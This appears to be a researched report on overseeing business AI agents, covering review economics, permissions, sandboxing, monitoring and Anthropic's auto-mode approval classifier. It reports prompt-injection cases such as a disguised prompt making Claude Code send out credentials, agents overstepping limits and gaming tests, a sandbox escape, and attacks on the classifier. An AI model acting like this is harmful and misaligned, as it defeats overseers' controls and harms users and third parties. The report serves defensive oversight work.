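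A company also needs evidence that the agent meets the standard, and much more of it for a stricter standard. If *n* independent cases contain no errors, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). It would need 89 correct invoices in a row to establish a rate below 3.3%, 448 for 0.67% and nearly 4,500 for 0.067%. Lonkar warns that invoices from the same supplier's template are not independent, so the company may need more than this.

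Safety engineers already combine autonomy with stakes in a similar way. *MIL-STD-882E* grades software by how much control it has over a dangerous function (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022, *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems*). In the most autonomous category, once the software fails, nothing outside it can prevent an accident. In the next, an independent person or system has time to step in after a failure. The category and the severity of the possible accident together determine how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test the software.

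Tran and colleagues also define independence strictly. Controllers must draw on different data and make their own decisions, among other requirements. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary of an invoice would not qualify.

The military standard uses the degree of control partly because engineers could not measure the chance of failure well enough. LDRA, a software-testing company, quotes the standard's statement that software reliability "cannot be estimated in the same manner as hardware". Rabanser and colleagues are more hopeful about measurement, so their approach can distinguish the clustered payer from the scattered payer, which have the same autonomy and stakes. But it depends on tests that resemble the agent's real work, whereas the military approach requires thorough engineering even when nobody can measure the risk.

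A score that combines the criteria can easily count the same thing twice. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates an agent's potential impact from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5. It gives direct access to a trading system with no human confirmation as an example of the highest impact, so removing human confirmation raises both ratings. Scoring the possible loss separately from the chance that someone prevents it would avoid this.

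### What the model leaves out

The invoice example assumes that the company knows how often each system errs and where. In practice the company has only an estimate, and underestimating the error rate can waste more time than overestimating it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker checking an AI system's drafts, where an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten hours to fix if missed. A worker who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value can lose 33.5 minutes per task, including the time to fix missed errors, while one who thinks it is ten times its true value loses about 7 minutes.

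Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on drafts containing figures from company filings. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer of each draft's nine figures and missed an error in 22.5% of drafts, up from none. The test used a single model, and people might behave differently. But the calculation gives a company good reason to err on the side of too much review at first.

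The model also doesn't account for errors that cause further errors. If an agent saves the wrong bank account number for a supplier, every later payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect to a similar model and finds that Deming's all-or-nothing rule doesn't always hold. In one of its examples, the expected harm from an unreviewed action is a third of the cost of a review, yet the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions.

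Accidental errors don't change in response to which invoices a company checks, but deliberate misbehaviour can. A fraudster who learned that the company checked only foreign invoices would send a domestic one, and an agent that was trying to hide something could do the same. A company that relies on a known pattern should therefore also check some of the other invoices at random, even though, under the model, those reviews are a waste of money.

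The 90% success rate would fall as reviewers got tired, as it did among Anthropic's testers. Reviewers also decide for themselves how much effort a review is worth. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that skimming becomes rational, even for someone who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote.

A company that counts only its own losses will choose too little oversight whenever someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose that $4,000 of each $5,000 error falls on suppliers, who go unpaid and cannot easily recover the money. The company then loses only $1,000 per error, so its break-even chance of error rises to 3.3% and it has no financial reason to review any of the scattered payer's invoices. The 20 errors would cost the suppliers $80,000, although counting the full $5,000 loss per error would have justified reviewing every invoice.

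## Permissions and sandboxing

A reviewer has to check each payment separately, but a company can set a limit once and have software apply it to everything the agent does afterwards. In the review model, a reviewer reduces the chance that an error gets through. A limit caps the loss from an error or makes the harmful action impossible, and the company can set one without knowing how often the agent errs.

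### How the limits work

An agent acts through its tools, so the most basic limit is the list of tools it can use. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that may not need to search the web because it already has the latest software documentation. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority, and argues that an agent should receive high-risk tools only when the task requires them and it is authorised to use them.

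A company can also grant an agent partial access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes three settings for a folder that a user shares with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work: read only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. The third would let the agent update a budget but not delete it, although the agent could presumably still enter wrong numbers.

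Credentials are the passwords or digital keys that let software into other systems. An agent that uses an employee's login can do whatever the employee can, and the records may not show which of them acted. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity and temporary authority, which the agent can't pass on and which never exceeds that of the person granting it. In Cowork, the user's credentials stay outside the sandbox. The agent gets a single-session token with fewer rights, which the company can revoke without locking out the user.

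*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from four other countries, describes a fictional company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. The company checks those permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and so gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The agencies recommend giving agents the least access their tasks need and checking authorisation at each action.

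Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, puts several limits on the agent that runs its monthly payroll. According to IMDA, the human resources director issues a digital credential before each run. The credential sets which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer in total (the base salaries plus a margin). Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The hardware also holds the salaries and account numbers, so the agent works with reference codes and has no sensitive data to leak.

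A sandbox restricts what an agent's programs can reach once they are running. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, which documents the sandbox in its coding agent Claude Code, explains that the operating system stops the agent's commands from changing files outside the project folder, while a separate program blocks connections to websites that nobody has approved. Both restrictions also cover any program that a command starts, so the agent can't avoid them by writing a script. The restrictions depend on each other because an agent with open network access could send out private keys it had read from the disk, and an agent that could write anywhere might alter the system to give itself network access.

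Claude Code's permissions apply to every tool, but its sandbox covers only the commands the agent runs. When Claude controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop, outside the sandbox. A company that sandboxes its agent should therefore check which tools the sandbox covers.

An agent can also work on a copy of the data, as Replit's agent has done since the company separated its test database from the live one. If the agent ruins the copy, someone can make another. Rollback, or restoring an earlier saved version, can protect live data, but it also discards any legitimate changes made since the last save. An online shop that saves its database every hour could lose up to an hour of orders. Rollback also works only if the agent can't alter the saved versions, and it can't undo effects outside the database, such as an email that a customer has already read.

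### Why a prompt is not a limit

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prompt as "a request, not an enforcement mechanism". In its tests, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent could act directly and 7.7% with a full set of enforced controls. Removing only the sandbox raised the rate to 30.8%, so the sandbox stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the other controls. The full benchmark used a model of the sandbox's behavior, with separate checks on the real software, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

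Anthropic found a similar weakness in a February 2026 exercise. A researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but also told Claude Code to send login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from a legitimate user, so it did not look like an attack. Blocking the outgoing connection would have stopped the theft whatever the model did.

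Defences within the model can still be strong. In a test of planted instructions, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 5–6% of the time when they could adapt over 100 attempts. But Anthropic acknowledges that such defences affect only what an agent tends to do, and recommends restricting the agent's environment first.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines agents that choose a more powerful tool than the task needs. It tests a prompt that tells them to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after a failure before moving to a stronger one. It also proposes training them to behave this way. Either method might make an agent more careful, but if the company can do without the powerful tool, removing it is simpler and more certain.

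Instructions are useful where nobody can write an exact rule. IMDA notes that harmful content takes too many forms for fixed rules to catch, and that a model may be better at judging it. An invoice agent's prompt might reasonably tell it to be polite to suppliers, since no access rule can define rudeness. The agent's payment limit, however, is a number that software can enforce. IMDA also recommends attempting forbidden actions before launch to check that the software blocks them.

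### Capping harm that nobody foresaw

In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had made changes in a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user wanted a place in a class but had not approved this way of getting one.

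Someone listing forbidden actions might not have thought to include changing another customer's booking. A rule that each customer's account could change only that customer's bookings would have blocked this, along with many other actions nobody had thought of. This is the advantage of listing what an agent may do instead of what it may not. Here the gym would have had to enforce the rule, because the user had no control over the booking system.

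The Australian agency and its partners advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency. Better models still need these precautions. Anthropic reports that its more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often by getting around unwritten restrictions. During a coding test, for instance, Claude models have searched a project's history for the answers.

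A spending cap lets a company calculate its worst case. If an agent can pay out at most $200,000 a day and staff check its payments against the bank statement every evening, a fault can cost at most $200,000 before anyone notices. If they check once every five working days, the figure is $1 million. A limit on each payment is not enough, because an agent that can send $5,000 at a time can still empty an account through repeated payments. The cap must also be able to block payments that would exceed it, unlike Knight Capital's $2 million limit, which the firm had never connected to its trading controls.

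However, a cap does little to prevent ordinary mistakes. The scattered payer's 20 errors cost $5,000 each, so all of them together would fit within a limit of $200,000 a day. Caps are most useful against rare disasters that a few hundred test runs would probably not reveal. To reduce ordinary mistakes, the company still needs reviews or a better agent.

An agent with a long record of good behaviour still needs limits, because the record usually describes how it behaves under normal conditions. An attacker who hides an instruction in an invoice may get even a predictable agent to do something it has never done before. Stability Solutions, a data infrastructure company in one of IMDA's case studies, gives its 26 internal agents wide access to company information. But when it built its first agent for outsiders, it gave the agent access only to selected data and had employees vet incoming messages.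 The company was right to consider who could send text to the agent, as well as how its agents had behaved so far.

### When nobody is there to refuse

Autonomy is a separate reason for strict limits. A clerk who releases each payment may notice one that the permissions should have blocked, but if the agent releases payments itself, only the permissions can stop a bad one in time.

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, most of which may have been harmless. They paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Anthropic added a sandbox in which the agent could work largely without asking, and the number of requests fell by 84%. Anthropic also provides a container in which the agent can run unattended.

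Anthropic isolates an agent more strictly when its users are less able to judge what it proposes. Claude Code's users are mostly developers who can read a command and see that it would delete their files. Cowork's users often can't, so Anthropic put the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and file storage. In the original design, nothing outside the virtual machine could grant an exception, so neither a tired user nor a persuasive attacker could obtain one. Anthropic later moved the agent outside because the whole product was unusable when the virtual machine failed to start, but the code that the agent runs stays inside.

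Both products might nominally have an approver, but an approver who can't understand the requests provides little protection. Anthropic isolates Cowork more strongly, in line with the checking it can realistically expect. Companies that set limits by autonomy should likewise treat an agent as unattended if its supervisor can't judge its actions.

Limits on an unattended agent also can't depend on a person to step in when they fail. By default, if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, the program displays a warning and runs commands without it. If the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox. These defaults are reasonable while a developer is at the keyboard, but when the agent runs unattended, nobody is there to read the warning or answer the request. Administrators can instead make the agent stop if the sandbox is unavailable, and allow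 only commands they have listed to run outside it.

Shavit and colleagues also suggest making long-running agents stop periodically until a person reviews and reauthorises them. MSD, the drug company with five levels of agency, considers monitoring alone insufficient at the highest levels. Before enabling those levels, it is adding software that enforces its policies while the agents run.

### Limits for the four invoice systems

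Some limits depend on neither autonomy nor unpredictability. None of the four invoice systems needs the personnel files, and neither preparer needs access to the bank, so the company should withhold that access however well the systems behave. It needs to grade only the access that would be useful. The table below shows one way to do this, using the costs and error rates from the review model.

| System | What it may do without asking | What software blocks |
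|---|---|---|
| Clustered payer | Pay domestic invoices from approved suppliers, up to a daily total | Foreign-currency payments and changes to bank details |
| Scattered payer | Pay approved suppliers less than about $1,667 at a time, up to a low daily total | All larger payments and changes to bank details |
| Clustered preparer | Draft any payment | Access to the bank |
| Scattered preparer | Draft any payment, using copies of the records in a sandbox | Access to the bank and the live records |

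The clustered payer can hold standing permissions because the company knows which work the agent does well. Reviewing its 50 foreign invoices would cost $1,500 and still miss an average of 1.8 errors, which would cost another $9,000. If the company instead blocked the agent from making foreign-currency payments and had a person process those invoices without error at $80 each, it would spend $4,000. The agent can pay the 950 domestic invoices on its own because they contain only two errors in total.

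The same approach would be wasteful for the scattered payer. Its errors could be anywhere, so avoiding them would mean processing all 1,000 invoices by hand for $80,000. Reviewing every invoice would cost $40,000, including losses from the two errors reviewers would miss. The company can instead block the agent from making large payments without review. At a 2% error rate, a $30 review is worthwhile only if an error would cost more than $1,667. If an error can't cost more than the payment itself, the agent can make payments below that amount alone. Larger ones need a reviewer, which in effect makes the agent a preparer for those invoices. If the company receives few small invoices and has nobody to review the rest, it should not deploy the scattered payer.

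The scattered preparer needs a sandbox but can have a lot of freedom inside it. It can run its own code, try a calculation five ways and ruin its copies of the records, because nothing leaves the sandbox except a draft payment for the clerk. Only the clerk should hold the bank credential, so that the agent can't skip the approval step, as some models did in the *Bank-World* tests.

OCBC, a Singapore bank, has a similar arrangement in its private banking business, according to IMDA. Agents read a customer's tax, property and company documents and draft a memo on the source of the customer's wealth. The agents start only when a fixed workflow triggers them, and people approve the memo before the bank relies on it.

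A sandbox does not improve an agent's output. The scattered preparer makes 20 errors per 1,000 invoices, and the clerk stops 80% of them, so four still get through. The extra reviewers in the review model stop 90%. The arrangement also works only when a person can judge the output. A clerk can compare a draft payment with an invoice, but a reviewer could easily miss one harmful line in a 10,000-line program, and that line would then run outside the sandbox.

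### How Dayos grades IT tickets

Dayos, an automation firm, sorted its types of IT request into three tiers based on severity, reversibility and how feasible human review is.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Severity and reversibility | Examples | Autonomy allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests | The agent resolves the ticket once the user confirms its proposal; no engineer takes part |
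| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Failed connections, corrections to how systems exchange data | The agent investigates and proposes a fix; an engineer must approve it |
| 3 | 10% | High severity, limited reversibility | Changes to live systems, security settings and permissions | None |

Dayos first decided how much harm each kind of mistake could do, then set how much autonomy to allow. This order avoids the circularity in which requiring approval lowers the autonomy level that made approval necessary. Dayos also doesn't need a single autonomy level for the whole agent, which can reset a password almost on its own but can't change a security setting.

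None of the three questions is about unpredictability either. If the agent began to mishandle password resets, the resets would stay in Tier 1 because they would still be low in severity and reversible. Dayos would have to discover the problem through complaints or its fortnightly audits, which is probably soon enough for password resets.

The agent also reads each ticket and judges how urgent and complex it is. It could mistake a security change for a routine request, because access requests are in Tier 1, changes to permissions are in Tier 3, and a badly worded ticket could look like either. The tiers are dependable only if software denies the agent the Tier 3 tools and locks the Tier 2 repair tools until an engineer approves their use.

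Dayos replaced its previous ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Those figures do not measure how often the agent makes mistakes or puts a ticket in the wrong tier.

### The loss of flexibility

Conventional software usually has a fixed purpose, so security staff can work out what access it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that this is much harder for a language model because it can carry out so many kinds of task. Agents typically have access to all their tools, whether or not the current task requires them.

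Tight limits prevent useful work. Anthropic's chatbot runs code in temporary containers, where it can do very little damage but has no lasting workspace or access to the user's files. Docker, a common tool for packaging software, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so developers who need it have to run it outside.

One solution is to change permissions with the task, so that an agent correcting a supplier's address gets write access to that one record for ten minutes. But someone or something has to decide what access the task needs. If the agent decides, it can grant itself too much, and the limit becomes as unpredictable as the agent. If a person decides, the agent has to wait. Fixed rules avoid both problems but work only for tasks that someone has anticipated. IMDA says most current authorisation systems use fixed permissions and do not adjust well to changing tasks.

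The objection is weak for paying invoices, where the company knows in advance which actions the job involves. It is much stronger for research or programming, where an agent is valuable partly because it finds methods nobody specified. For that work, a sandbox with many tools is usually better than a short tool list, because it restricts where the agent can have an effect without restricting its methods. Limits can also allow wider use. Anthropic points out that an agent with read-only access to a database is suitable for far more deployments than one that can change live data.

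### Permitted actions that combine into harm

Two permissions that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. If an invoice agent can pay only approved suppliers, its payments seem well contained. If it can also edit suppliers' bank details, it can send money to any account. Checking each permission separately would not reveal this. An agent with 10 permissions has 45 pairs to check, and one with 30 has 435, not counting longer sequences.

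The Australian agency and its partners warn that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated. They recommend dividing work among agents with separate roles, such as one that reads information and another that acts on it. In the invoice example, one agent could propose changes to bank details and another could make payments, with neither able to do both. This division fails if the agents can approve each other's requests, as *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* also notes.

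An agent may also get a person to do what it isn't allowed to do itself. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to send email and uses it to persuade someone to take a forbidden action. Permission to send messages therefore gives an agent some of the power of everyone who might receive them. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about network restrictions after an outside researcher showed that data could leave Cowork through a website on its approved list. Anthropic now judges the risk more realistically by treating approval of a website as permission to use every function there.

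### When isolation fails

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which isolation failed and OpenAI agents attacked another company (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Shavit and colleagues had already doubted in 2023 that existing sandboxes could reliably contain highly capable agents.

The main argument for using limits on unpredictable systems is that a company does not need to foresee everything an agent might do inside a sandbox. This argument depends on the agent being unable to get out, which becomes harder to establish as agents get better at finding weaknesses in software. A sandbox that safely holds an erratic agent that reads invoices may be inadequate for an agent skilled at breaking into computers, even if the second agent makes fewer mistakes.

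Companies can reduce the damage from a failure by keeping credentials outside the sandbox and separating high-risk agents from other systems. Anthropic also advises them to use established isolation software where possible. In its own products, the standard components held up, but the parts it had built itself had flaws. If an agent could cause serious harm by escaping its sandbox, a company should not run it without a second, independent barrier.

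Stronger isolation can also make an agent harder to watch. The virtual machine that confined Claude in Cowork also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators could retrieve records of what Claude had done but could not follow it live, so they might learn that an agent was misbehaving only after it had finished.

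## Approval and monitoring while an agent runs

Limits do not stop an agent from doing something that is permitted but wrong. An invoice agent that may pay only approved suppliers can still pay one of them twice for the same invoice. To catch such errors, a person or a monitoring program has to check the agent's actions, and the company has to decide when to check.

### Five forms of attention

The most cautious way to oversee a running agent is to approve each action, but a coding agent that takes 200 actions in an afternoon will then interrupt its user 200 times.

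Approval at checkpoints means fewer interruptions, because the agent works freely between a few chosen points, such as the end of its planning or the moment before it changes a live system. People seem to review these checkpoints more carefully than individual actions. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Part of the gap must exist because a plan leaves more room for disagreement than a routine command. Approving a plan gives no protection if the agent later departs from it.

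With live monitoring, the agent does not wait for approval, but a person or a program can interrupt it. This works when harm builds up slowly, as when an agent starts rewriting the wrong part of a codebase, but not for a bank transfer, which is complete before anyone reads the log entry.

Reviewing a random sample of an agent's runs after they finish costs little and lets reviewers take their time, but it easily misses rare events. If only one run went badly wrong, a company that reads 5% of runs has a 5% chance of reading that one.

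The agent can also stop and ask for help when it is unsure. This takes nobody's time until the agent asks, but it works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, and for many current models the difference is only slight.

### How people oversee agents in practice

The best evidence on how people divide their attention is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which draws on two sources. The first is Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from beginning to end, but nearly all of them involve programming. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (requests by a model to use a tool) from agents that thousands of outside customers had built on Anthropic's models. These calls cover more kinds of work, but the researchers could not link them into complete runs. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify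 the records instead of reading them themselves.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, users went from interrupting 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work Claude does before it stops or someone stops it. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

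That is plausible, but other explanations fit too. Claude Code required approval by default, so some users may have disliked the setting all along and only later changed it. Experienced users may also attempt harder work, which needs more correction. The figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been unusual from the start.

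The most common reason for interrupting Claude was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions show that people were following the work, but not that they would have noticed a dangerous command.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. It stopped more often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) than to get approval for an action (11%). Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

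Among the outside customers' agents, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when no one was. People were less involved in the complex tasks even though these give an agent more decisions to make and more ways to go wrong. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users.

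The researchers also had Claude score each tool call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, then averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 and 4.4. A company that based oversight on autonomy alone would watch the reminders more closely than the records. Few groups scored high on both, and many of the riskiest were probably security tests. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

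The scores are rough because Claude assigned them using its general judgement, without fixed criteria for each level. It gave autonomous cryptocurrency trading a risk score of only 2.2, and Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real. The study also did not score unpredictability, so it cannot show whether people watch unpredictable agents more closely.

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It measured who made the decisions, not how often people approved actions or interrupted the agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A typical instruction from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about twelve.

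Claude Code has also changed since February. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, in which software approves most actions, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Approving every action is therefore no longer the default for new users.

### When alarms are mostly false

Unpredictability is a strong reason to watch an agent while it works. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that most companies can't afford to test enough of a flexible agent's possible failures beforehand, so some checking has to happen during the run.

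But unpredictability also makes monitoring harder. Many monitors flag unusual behaviour, and an erratic agent behaves unusually even when nothing is wrong. Suppose two agents each complete 10,000 runs, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 9 of those 10 for each agent. The agents differ only in how often their harmless runs set off an alarm.

| | Agent with steady habits | Erratic agent |
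|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs caught | 9 | 9 |
| Share of harmless runs that set off an alarm | 1% | 20% |
| False alarms | About 100 | About 1,998 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 8% | About 0.4% |

At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 18 hours to find the steady agent's nine harmful runs and about 335 hours to find the erratic agent's. With the costs used earlier for invoices, a review is worth its cost only when the chance of error is above 0.67%, so the erratic agent's alarms would not be worth reviewing.

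An erratic agent might well cause harm more often, which would make its alarms more reliable. But even with 100 harmful runs instead of 10, only about 4% of its alarms would be real. Its alarms would be as reliable as the steady agent's only if nearly 200 of its runs were harmful.

These numbers are invented, but false alarms are a real problem. In tests of mainstream safety monitors for agents, between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms came from safe runs, according to *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026). The monitors often gave true and false alarms similar scores, so reviewers could not rely on the scores to decide which alarms to check first. In ordinary work, where harmful runs are probably much rarer than in safety tests, an even larger share of alarms would be false.

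Making a monitor less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more failures through. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that learns from records of an agent's past runs and raises an alarm when the agent loops too often. In a simulation with a coding agent, a strict threshold produced no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. A looser one caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. That is a good result, but alarms are more likely to be correct when failures are common, and agents fail at programming tasks far more often than they cause serious harm. On some other datasets, the monitor could not tell failing runs from normal ones and raised too many alarms.

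For an erratic agent, it is better to base alarms on the effects of its actions than on departures from its usual behavior. For example, an alert for payments to bank accounts a supplier has never used will not go off just because the agent behaves oddly while making a correct payment. But someone has to anticipate each harmful effect, which is hardest for the agents that most need monitoring.

### When the agent is nearly always right

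A steady agent causes the opposite problem. Someone who reads its runs without a monitor will see 999 harmless ones for every harmful one, and few people can stay alert through that.

Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) summarises her argument that automating routine work turns people into supervisors but takes away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. Later researchers found that reliable automation makes people monitor it less. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. Their error rates were around 55% even when they had the information to catch the mistake.

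Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks in which a coding agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code with a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects. They were confident anyway, in some cases after running generic checks that could not have revealed the problem. Being active and feeling attentive are therefore poor evidence that someone is overseeing an agent well.

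Silent errors can get past experts too. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, describe fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

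The laboratory's lead researcher also described a mistake that can occur when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one. Every label shifts by one video frame, but the program runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible.

Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical. In another case Passi and Singh discuss, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about presidents' birthplaces. The biologists had a better way to catch some mistakes. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions shows within seconds whether the analysis has gone wrong early on, though it would not reveal a one-frame shift. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) supports checking selected evidence, since participants in its user studies missed small but important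 errors when they had to read a long list of an agent's steps.

Passi and Singh also argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people grow complacent. The fieldwork doesn't test this, since the scientists were looking for failures as part of their job and nobody compared how closely they watched reliable and unreliable agents. It does show that a correct answer can hide a bad method, which could give a wrong answer next time if the chosen fly isn't average.

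*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that attention declines among people who review agents' code. It studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes that agents proposed to open-source software. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and comments on the code fell by 22%. These pooled figures may exaggerate the change, since the rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

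Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation but cannot rule out that the agents improved. If they did, checking less was partly sensible, because fewer reviews are worthwhile when errors are less likely. Checking less becomes dangerous when the company still relies on the reviewer to catch the agent's errors. A company can plan for one error in a thousand if it has decided to accept that rate, but if it wrongly believes a reviewer is stopping nine in ten of those errors, it may give the agent more access than it should.

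### What an approver can judge

Even without fatigue, someone who reads every approval request carefully may not understand what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, people had switched off the requests or approved everything automatically. In 31, the request contained too little information. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

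Approvals are also a poor guide to what people want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that software practitioners who repeatedly approve something may do so from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver, rather than because they trust the agent more. It suggests that requests should show whether an action can be undone. This would help people focus on higher-stakes requests, even if they approve most of what they see.

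Asking people to approve fewer actions does not necessarily make them more selective. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these oversteps. In another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and left participants to decide on the other ten, including all seven oversteps. That group approved 46% of the oversteps.

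A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could have forbidden whole categories, but for 114 of their 140 rules they chose to have the assistant ask each time. When it asked about an overstep, they approved 67% of the time. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so assignment was not fully random. Some participants may also have wanted the lounge pass. Even so, having the assistant ask first provided much less protection than it appeared to offer.

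### Automated approval

In Claude Code's auto mode, another model does most of the approver's job. Claude can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because the user can review and reverse such edits later. The model, a classifier, checks most other actions, including commands, web requests and changes outside the project, and allows or blocks each one before it takes effect.

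Anthropic says the classifier's rules cover four main dangers: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. The classifier must also decide whether the user authorised the action. For example, "Clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch. The classifier sees the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the files and web pages Claude has read. This makes it harder for the agent, or for an instruction planted in a web page, to persuade the classifier to approve an action.

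A fast filter examines each action, and only those it flags get a slower assessment. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program prompts the user. If nobody is there, it stops.

In Anthropic's tests from March 2026, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real "overeager" ones, in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. Adding the slower assessment reduced the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The set contained only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate with both steps could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

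Anthropic reported in August that, in later tests, auto mode blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while paid testers given the same commands had caught 13.6%. Its performance did not decline during long sessions. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic used some of them to improve it. However, *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing that found a miss rate as high as 81%, with 36.8% of actions falling outside the classifier's scope.

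The range is wide because the tests used different actions, and none of them represents a company's own work. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

In March, the software developer Simon Willison was unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because they do not give the same result every time, and preferred a sandbox with fixed rules (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). After seeing the August results, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval. But 11% of the dangerous commands had still got through, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks. Later that month, after a security researcher reported a way past auto mode, Willison again recommended a sandbox for agents that might attract attackers (Willison, 2026, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5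 Auto Mode*).

This is a good argument against relying on auto mode alone, but a sandbox cannot entirely replace it. A sandbox that lets an agent update a project also lets it make an update the user did not want. The classifier might detect such an update, and it works without a person present, which makes it particularly useful for highly autonomous agents.

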